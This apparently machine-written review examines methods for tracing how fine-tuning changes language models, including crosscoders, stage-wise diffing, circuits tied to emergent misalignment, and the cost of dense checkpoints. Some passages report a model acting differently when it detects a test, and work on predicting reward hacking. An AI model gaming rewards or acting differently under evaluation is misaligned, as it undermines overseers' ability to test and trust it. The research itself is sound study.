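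Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)]

| Norm in base model | Norm in chat model | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Base-only |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 1 | 3 | 0.83 | Unclassified |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | Chat-only |

Features with scores from 0 to 0.1 are base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 are shared, and those from 0.9 to 1 are chat-only. Lindsey and colleagues found that features divided cleanly into these three groups, which made the chat-only features look like concepts that fine-tuning had added.

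### Why the penalty creates false new features

Minder and colleagues found that many of these features also exist in the base model. The L1 penalty can hide them in two ways.

Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weak in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and λ is 0.2. The best decoder norm d for the base model minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.2d. The minimum is at zero, because any larger d adds more penalty than it removes in reconstruction error. The best norm for the chat model is 0.9. The feature therefore gets a score of 1 and looks entirely new, although the base model already contains a weaker version of the concept.

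Latent decoupling can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. A shared feature with a norm of 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss when its activation is 1. Two separate features, one for each model, add the same total. Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder may represent an unchanged concept as one base-only and one chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

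They developed latent scaling to detect both problems. For each supposedly new feature, they calculate the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and compare the two:

ν = β^base / β^chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses help explain why a feature can wrongly appear specific to the chat model. If the feature is in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder misses, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the reconstructed part, other features already represent the concept.

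In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed these tests. The proposed fix, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features per batch of text. Two separate features count twice towards that limit, while a shared feature counts once, so training favours shared features. Removing the penalty also removes the direct pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the tests.

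Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations and let the later layers of the chat model produce the output. They compared the top and bottom halves of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features. In the first nine tokens they measured, adding the top half removed 50% of the difference from the normal chat model, and adding the bottom half removed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, high-scoring features did no better than lower-scoring ones.

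Even the BatchTopK crosscoder gives an incomplete account. Over full responses, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct affected chat behaviour at least as much as its learned features did. Of the chat-only features, 40% responded mainly to the markers that structure a conversation. This fits the cue-following results, in which chat format strongly affected how the model used existing heads.

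*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the BatchTopK fix because of these artefacts. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) combines BatchTopK with another remedy, proposed earlier by Lindsey and colleagues. This remedy reserves some features for concepts that both models share and gives each of those features the same decoder direction in both models.

### Rotated features and stage-wise diffing

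A norm can't show whether a feature's direction has changed. If the direction is (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model, both norms are 1 and the feature counts as shared, even though the directions are at right angles. The angle between the two directions measures this change, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses it to separate shared features that fine-tuning preserved, strengthened or weakened from those it redirected.

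A change in when a feature activates is harder to detect. Suppose a base-model feature responds to requests for illegal instructions, and after fine-tuning it also responds to insults. The crosscoder gives each feature one activation per text, shared by both models, so it may represent the broader response as a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now activates on different text.

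Stage-wise diffing starts with an existing dictionary instead of learning a joint one. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) takes an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning and continues training it on the fine-tuned model. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can compare its direction before and after. A cosine similarity of 0.99 suggests that the feature hardly changed, while a feature with a similarity of 0.3 is worth closer study.

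Comparing features before and after fine-tuning usually involves changing both the model and the text used to train the SAE, and either change can rotate a feature. Changing them one at a time helps separate their effects. Further SAE training can also rotate features when neither has changed, so a useful baseline is to train the SAE for the same number of extra steps on the original model and text. Circuit discovery has a similar problem with noise. Bricken and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

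### How features form during pre-training

Crosscoders can also compare many checkpoints from one training run. *Learning to Read Out* gives each feature a separate decoder direction for every checkpoint:

ĥ^(t) = Σ f_j d_j^(t) + b^(t)

where t is the checkpoint. If the norms of d_j at four checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the feature formed mostly between the second and third. A steady norm with a changing direction means that the feature is drifting.

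Ge and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study pre-training. According to Barez and colleagues, Ge's group and others found that features for individual tokens and surface patterns appear first, and more abstract features appear later. Barez and colleagues also cite work that found a feature's direction can keep drifting after its meaning has settled. An SAE trained on one checkpoint therefore works less well on another, and a feature may seem to weaken when only its direction has changed.

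*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit et al., 2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. It measured how each feature's causal effect on a task was divided among the checkpoints, rather than relying only on norms. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had 53% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the third. For a feature that detected singular nouns for women, the shares were 55%, 10% and 34%. Comparing only the first two checkpoints would have suggested that this feature was disappearing.

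The method works less well when checkpoints are far apart, where more features in the dictionary were never active and replacing the activations with their reconstructions increased the model's loss more. Fine-tuning checkpoints are usually much closer together, so the method should work better on them. In a run that produces emergent misalignment, researchers could use it to check whether the toxic persona feature grows, rotates or starts to respond to different text before the harmful answers appear.

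### From features to components and connections

A feature comparison can show that a concept became more active, but not which attention heads or MLP layers wrote it or which later components used it. If the toxic persona feature doubles in strength, an early head may have started to respond to ordinary questions as if they were jailbreaks, or an MLP layer may write more of the feature in response to the same input. The feature could also stay the same while a later layer responds to it more strongly, and comparing its activations would not reveal that change. Telling these circuit changes apart requires patching components and the connections between them.

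Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. In each fine-tuned model, they found a direction in layer 23 that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then copied each attention head's output into the original model and measured how far the activations moved in that direction.

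Three heads were among the top five in all three models, although the researchers ranked 368 heads. Next, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment before replacement | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
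| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. On fixed answers, the swapped outputs restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on average, so the heads have similar effects in all three models.

The results are good evidence that these heads contribute to misalignment, although the generation test used only nine questions. The overlap between the models is less surprising given that Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Shared content or style could therefore have favoured the same heads. They also found that replacing the medical model's top heads in a model trained on good medical advice hardly changed its preference between aligned and misaligned answers. Ranking the heads in that model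 would help show whether the shared heads are specific to misalignment or respond to fine-tuning on advice in general.

The experiment identifies heads but not the connections between them. One shared head is in layer 18 and the other two are in layer 21, so the layer 18 head could affect the answer through the other two or independently of them. Path patching could distinguish these possibilities. Repeating it at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning would show whether the connections change when the adapter changes direction, when it grows, or only when the model starts to give harmful answers.

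## Why few studies follow circuits through fine-tuning

Researchers rarely repeat circuit experiments at checkpoints throughout a fine-tuning run. Before 2025, circuit studies of fine-tuning usually compared the model before training with the model after it. Several groups have since followed circuits through a run, mostly in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At that size, compute is no longer the main obstacle. It probably matters more that most behaviours changed by post-training have no well-understood circuit, and that researchers disagree about whether a model's training history is worth studying.

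### The studies so far

The table sorts the main studies that traced heads, neurons or edges across fine-tuning. The number of checkpoints includes the starting model.

| Design | Study | Model | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Prakash and colleagues | Llama and three fine-tuned versions | 7B | 2 per comparison |
| Before and after | Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 355M | 2 |
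| Before and after | Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, Gemma 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | 355M–8B | 2 |
| Before and after | Kong and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and their diffusion versions | 7B | 2 |
| Before and after | Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5 | 3B | 2 |
| Stage by stage | Gupta and colleagues | Tulu-3, OLMo-2 | 7B–70B | Up to 4 |
| Stage by stage | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | OLMo-2 | 1B for the analysis of heads | 3 |
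| Series within a run | Wang and colleagues, on arithmetic | Pythia | 1.4B | 11 |
| Series within a run | Chhabra and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 124M | At least 6 |
| Series within a run | Ou and colleagues | GPT-2, TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 | 124M–1.3B | A series over 7–25 epochs |
| Series within a run | *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* | Llama | 1B | One per epoch, up to 10 epochs |
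| Series within a run | Rojas Nunez and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 3B | At least 3 per method |

All five series date from 2025 or 2026, so the gap has shrunk. But two of them, by Ou and colleagues and in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used continued training on ordinary text, which is closer to pre-training. Three checkpoints are also far fewer than the 8 to 15 Bau Lab recommends. None of the five covers all the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The stage-by-stage studies do, but they don't show what happens within a stage.

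*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also extracted circuits during SFT and found that attention components changed more than MLP components throughout. The paper suggests that knowledge in MLP layers is harder to move because these layers have many more parameters. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since Zucchet and colleagues found that when a model learned new facts, its attention patterns stayed stable while its MLP memories were disrupted. The two results are compatible if an MLP layer can keep its place in a circuit while its contents change.

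The densest series of checkpoints from early in fine-tuning comes from speech models. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) fine-tuned three of them at three learning rates and saved a checkpoint after each of the first ten steps. It then patched activations in both directions between each of the 90 checkpoints and its pre-trained model. Because it patched at the boundaries between layers, the results show how functional changes spread through the layers but don't identify a circuit.

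Other studies with closely spaced checkpoints track features or directions in the activations, as Nghiem and colleagues did to monitor emergent misalignment. Shi and colleagues ranked features at successive checkpoints and found that the ranking changed little during SFT, when some features stayed in the top 50 throughout. During RL, many features entered or left the top 50 from one checkpoint to the next. Comparing only the first and last models would miss this turnover, though some of it may be noise, as it may be when edges near a circuit's cut-off enter or leave the circuit.

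Two reviews show what the field has concentrated on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) called for better ways to study how mechanisms evolve during training and listed predicting the capabilities that arise in fine-tuning as an open problem. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has a long chapter on learning dynamics, but its circuit examples come from pre-training or small synthetic tasks. Its fine-tuning examples are mostly about features, activation directions and behaviour.

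Most of the model-diffing methods in the survey also compare features. Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing computation, using one of these methods to train a correction that makes the base model's MLP layers reproduce what the fine-tuned layers do. The correction shows how a layer's transformation of its input changes, but not which attention heads supply the input or use the result.

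### Public checkpoints

Barez and colleagues note that training checkpoints remain difficult to obtain. For pre-training, though, researchers have had good public series for years. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, and a Stanford group released five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each with a different random seed and about 600 checkpoints.

Circuit researchers have used much sparser public checkpoints for post-training than for pre-training. Pythia's checkpoints cover only pre-training. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have checkpoints from the ends of SFT, DPO and RL, and studies of OLMo 3 models have also compared checkpoints from the ends of stages.

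The shortage of checkpoints is a good explanation for the lack of dense series from real assistant training. Tulu-3's SFT stage alone used 939,000 examples, and few academic groups would repeat it just to save more checkpoints. But the shortage doesn't explain the lack of series on narrow tasks, where researchers can do the fine-tuning themselves. Wang and colleagues' run on addition and subtraction, for example, took only about 250 updates.

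Storage isn't a serious obstacle for such runs either. A full copy of a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 11 copies take about 31 gigabytes. With LoRA, only the adapter changes, so each checkpoint only needs to store the adapter. If the adapter has 0.88% as many parameters as the model, that takes about 25 megabytes.

Some series of fine-tuning checkpoints have also been public for years without attracting much work. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, includes toy language models with one and four layers that were further trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, with 163 checkpoints from that training. Making checkpoints public is therefore not enough to get them widely studied, though toy models may be too simple for many of the questions that interest researchers.

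### What a dense series would cost

The amount of compute needed depends mostly on how researchers find the circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) contrasts exact patching, which runs the model once for every edge, with gradient methods such as EAP-IG, which need only a small, fixed number of runs.

Suppose a group fine-tunes a model the size of Pythia-1.4B on five tasks, with three random seeds per task, and saves 11 checkpoints per run. It then has to extract

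11 checkpoints × 3 seeds × 5 tasks = 165 circuits

If the group uses 200 pairs of prompts for each circuit, exact patching of about 231,000 edges takes

165 × 200 × 231,000 ≈ 7.6 billion runs of the model

One run of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a 20-token prompt takes about 56 billion operations, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about seven weeks to complete all the runs.

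With EAP-IG, each pair of prompts requires two ordinary runs and five runs with gradients. A run with gradients costs about three times as much as an ordinary one, so the total per pair is equivalent to 17 runs. The 165 circuits then take

165 × 200 × 17 = 561,000 runs

This is about five minutes of computation at the same speed. Loading checkpoints and inefficient hardware use could stretch that to hours, but probably not to weeks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes relevance patching as requiring even less computation, because it needs only one backward pass through the model.

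A noise baseline needn't take much extra compute, because researchers who save EAP-IG's scores for each prompt can resample them without running the model again. They would still need extra runs to test whether the resampled circuits are faithful.

Finding out what the components do takes the most effort. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, tested the IOI algorithm at only about a third of the larger models' checkpoints. Researchers also have to propose a role for each head, design prompts that test it, and check whether the role has changed. Automation can help with the repeated tests, but the first explanation still takes a lot of human work.

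Compute is a bigger obstacle for large models. Extracting the same 165 circuits with EAP-IG from a 70-billion-parameter model, using 500-token prompts, would take about four and a half days of computation at that speed, and the model would have to be spread over several processors. The 15 training runs could require much more compute. Limited compute is therefore a reasonable explanation for why large assistants lack replicated series, but a weak one for GPT-2 small or Pythia-1.4B.

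### The need for a circuit that someone already understands

Following a circuit requires a task with a clear measure of success. The Mary-and-John task has one, and researchers have described the heads involved in detail, so Chhabra and colleagues could check whether fine-tuning had changed the name movers. No comparable measure or description exists for writing a helpful reply.

Neel Nanda, who guessed that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing circuits, advises researchers to understand the final model well before they study its training. Otherwise they have to work out at the same time what the components do and how they change. The advice is sensible, but it steers research towards the few circuits that people have already worked out. Researchers who follow it can also miss mechanisms that disappear before training ends.

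Researchers need to search for a circuit again at each checkpoint, even when the task is well understood. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the pre-training of Pythia models. Early in Pythia-1B's training, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until training ended at step 143,000. No model had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

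Agreement is easy to study because the answer is one word, a few attention heads account for most of the behavior, and pre-trained models already perform well. Tasks that a base model fails are harder to study because there may be no meaningful circuit at the start of fine-tuning. The shortage of understood circuits therefore limits research most on these tasks, where results would be most informative because fine-tuning is most likely to build new circuits.

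### Fine-tuning recipes

Pre-training runs resemble each other more than fine-tuning runs do. Most language models learn to predict the next token in a broad mixture of text, so Olsson and colleagues could look for the same transition in 34 models. A fine-tuning run can use 200 examples or 939,000, apply SFT or RL, and train small adapters or all the weights.

Different post-training can make the same base model behave quite differently. Gupta and colleagues compared Tulu-3 with Meta's assistant, both of which start from Llama-3.1-8B. A cue pointing to a wrong answer raised that answer's probability by 0.15 to 0.16 less in Meta's assistant than in Tulu-3. Studying only one of these assistants could mislead researchers about how post-training affects cue-following in the other.

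Learning rates also affect when changes happen. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* identified the checkpoint between steps 2 and 9 at which each speech model made the most transcription errors:

| Model | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | Step 6 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| FireRed-LLM | Step 7 | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| MiMo-Audio | Step 8 | Step 6 | Step 5 |

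In all three models, the step with the highest error came latest at the highest learning rate. This method always selects a step, even if the error curve has no real peak, so small differences in the table may mean little. But a researcher who saved only steps 1 and 10 would miss any collapse and recovery in between.

Variation between recipes makes it risky to generalise from one run, which is a reason to vary the recipe deliberately. Combining three training methods, two ways of updating the weights and three learning rates gives 18 recipes. Testing each on five tasks with three seeds would take 270 runs, which is a lot but feasible for small models. If the same connections changed in most runs, researchers would have a result about fine-tuning rather than about one recipe.

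### Explaining a change and predicting it

Most research on how mechanisms form is retrospective, including the work on progress measures for grokking. Barez and colleagues say nearly all the evidence for early-warning signs inside models comes from retrospective work. A prospective test fixes the measure and the prediction before anyone knows the outcome.

The distinction matters because a search through enough measures will usually find one that changed before the behaviour did. Suppose a researcher tracks 100 unrelated quantities, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to change just before the behaviour does. About five of them will look like early-warning signs, and the researcher would need new training runs to tell whether any of the five is useful.

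Forecasting what a model will memorise is closer to a prospective test. In 2023, Biderman and a different group of colleagues used smaller models and a large model's early checkpoints to try to predict, before full training, which training sequences the large model would memorise. A missed case would be worse than a false alarm, because the developer would train a full model that leaks the sequence, while a false alarm would waste only a cheap trial run. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues still describe the question as open.

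Some forecasts use fine-tuning itself. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of data, they could use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Other researchers used reward-model uncertainty, the diversity of a model's answers and its drift from the original model to predict reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. In about 82% of comparisons, their method gave a higher risk estimate to a case that was followed by reward hacking than to one that was not.

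These forecasts don't require a circuit. To justify the extra work, a circuit measure would have to provide earlier warnings, produce fewer errors or lead to a better remedy. Nobody has yet shown any of these advantages for fine-tuning. *Beyond Static Interpretability* comes closest to predicting which components will matter after SFT, but it relied on finished models to choose its settings. In a convincing test, researchers would apply those settings to new tasks and models and publish the predicted components before the full run.

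It can also be hard to decide what counts as a change worth predicting. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined small models step by step and found sharp jumps in some predictions, which it attributes to the softmax function. If the difference between two logits rises from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the probability of the first token relative to the second goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the rise in probability happens in the middle two steps, even though the internal change is steady.

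The jumps also appeared in Pythia-70M with LoRA, which left the token vectors fixed, so they don't require a sudden reorganisation of those vectors. This result doesn't rule out sudden changes in circuits elsewhere, but it means a researcher who sees a jump in behaviour during fine-tuning should check the logits before looking for a circuit that formed at that moment.

### Whether the history of a model is worth the effort

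Some researchers would study finished models first even if there were no practical obstacles to following circuits through training. Nanda finds training dynamics scientifically interesting but has doubted that studying them is necessary for understanding a particular frontier model. A finished model is already hard to understand, and tracking how it changes during training is harder still. He also worried that superficial insights into training could help developers build better models faster without making those models much easier to understand.

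Pragmatic interpretability, an approach Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025, gives a related reason for different priorities. They argue that researchers should choose measurable tasks that are likely to help make future models safe, and use whatever method works. Barez and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed this evaluation awareness, which let them test the model's behaviour without fully explaining the mechanism.

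On this view, researchers should weigh a dense series of checkpoints against a probe or steering vector that may be useful within weeks. Near-term usefulness is a fair standard for research meant to make a particular model safer. It is less suitable for deciding whether a scientific explanation is correct, because an intervention can work for reasons its designers misunderstand.

Naomi Saphra argued in 2023 that researchers can fully understand a model's internals only by considering how those internals developed. A component in the finished model may have had a different function earlier, or may no longer have one. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, illustrate this with selective neurons, which respond to particular output classes. These neurons seemed promising for interpretability because each appeared to have one clear meaning. In 2021, Leavitt and Morcos found that such selectivity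 harmed performance. Ranadive and colleagues explained this result in 2023 by showing that the neurons were left over from early training.

Nanda allowed for this possibility when he expressed his doubt, writing that training might matter more if finished models turned out to be full of useless structures learned early on. Selective neurons are an example of such leftovers, but one example doesn't show how common they are in language models. Researchers also discovered that selectivity was harmful before they explained its origin, so they needed the training history to explain the finding, but not to start doubting what the neurons contributed.

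DPO barely changes the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium, so someone who examined only their weights could conclude that the model was as toxic as before. Measuring the neurons' activations before and after DPO was enough to correct this mistake. Researchers need closely spaced checkpoints to determine the order of changes, such as whether the activations fell before the model's answers became less toxic or at the same time.

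Biderman and colleagues also argue that better engineering is not sufficient. They accept that developers can improve models through large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes, without a theory of training. But they object that these methods give little warning of new failures, and that a fix that works at one scale may not work at the next. They want a science that would let developers first predict the outcome of training, then change its course, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties.

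The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the science has to be about circuits. Biderman and colleagues' best example of successful prediction is scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss from its size and the amount of training without describing any internal mechanism. They would reply, correctly, that prediction alone isn't understanding, but a developer who only wants to avoid a failed run may not need an explanation.

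In response to safety pragmatism, they agree that developers often need immediate fixes, and they propose research on training in addition to those fixes. There is good evidence that such research can help. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, so changing what a model learns can sometimes work better than suppressing it later.

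But Biderman and colleagues also say that recurring failures such as jailbreaks result directly from the habit of fixing problems after training. This claim goes further than their evidence. The many cases they cite in which safety training fails show that it is brittle, but a model designed differently from the start might have other weaknesses. Data filtering also succeeded without anyone following a circuit, so its success supports research on training in general more than it supports studies that follow circuits through fine-tuning.

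The two sides disagree less about fine-tuning than about pre-training. Barez and colleagues point out that post-training is itself a training process, and they say that behaviours such as sycophancy arise mainly there. Developers can also still change post-training when they find a problem. In the case of the cue-following that Gupta and colleagues studied, developers could use checkpoints from the first few hundred updates to find out when training starts to activate the existing heads, and so when to intervene.
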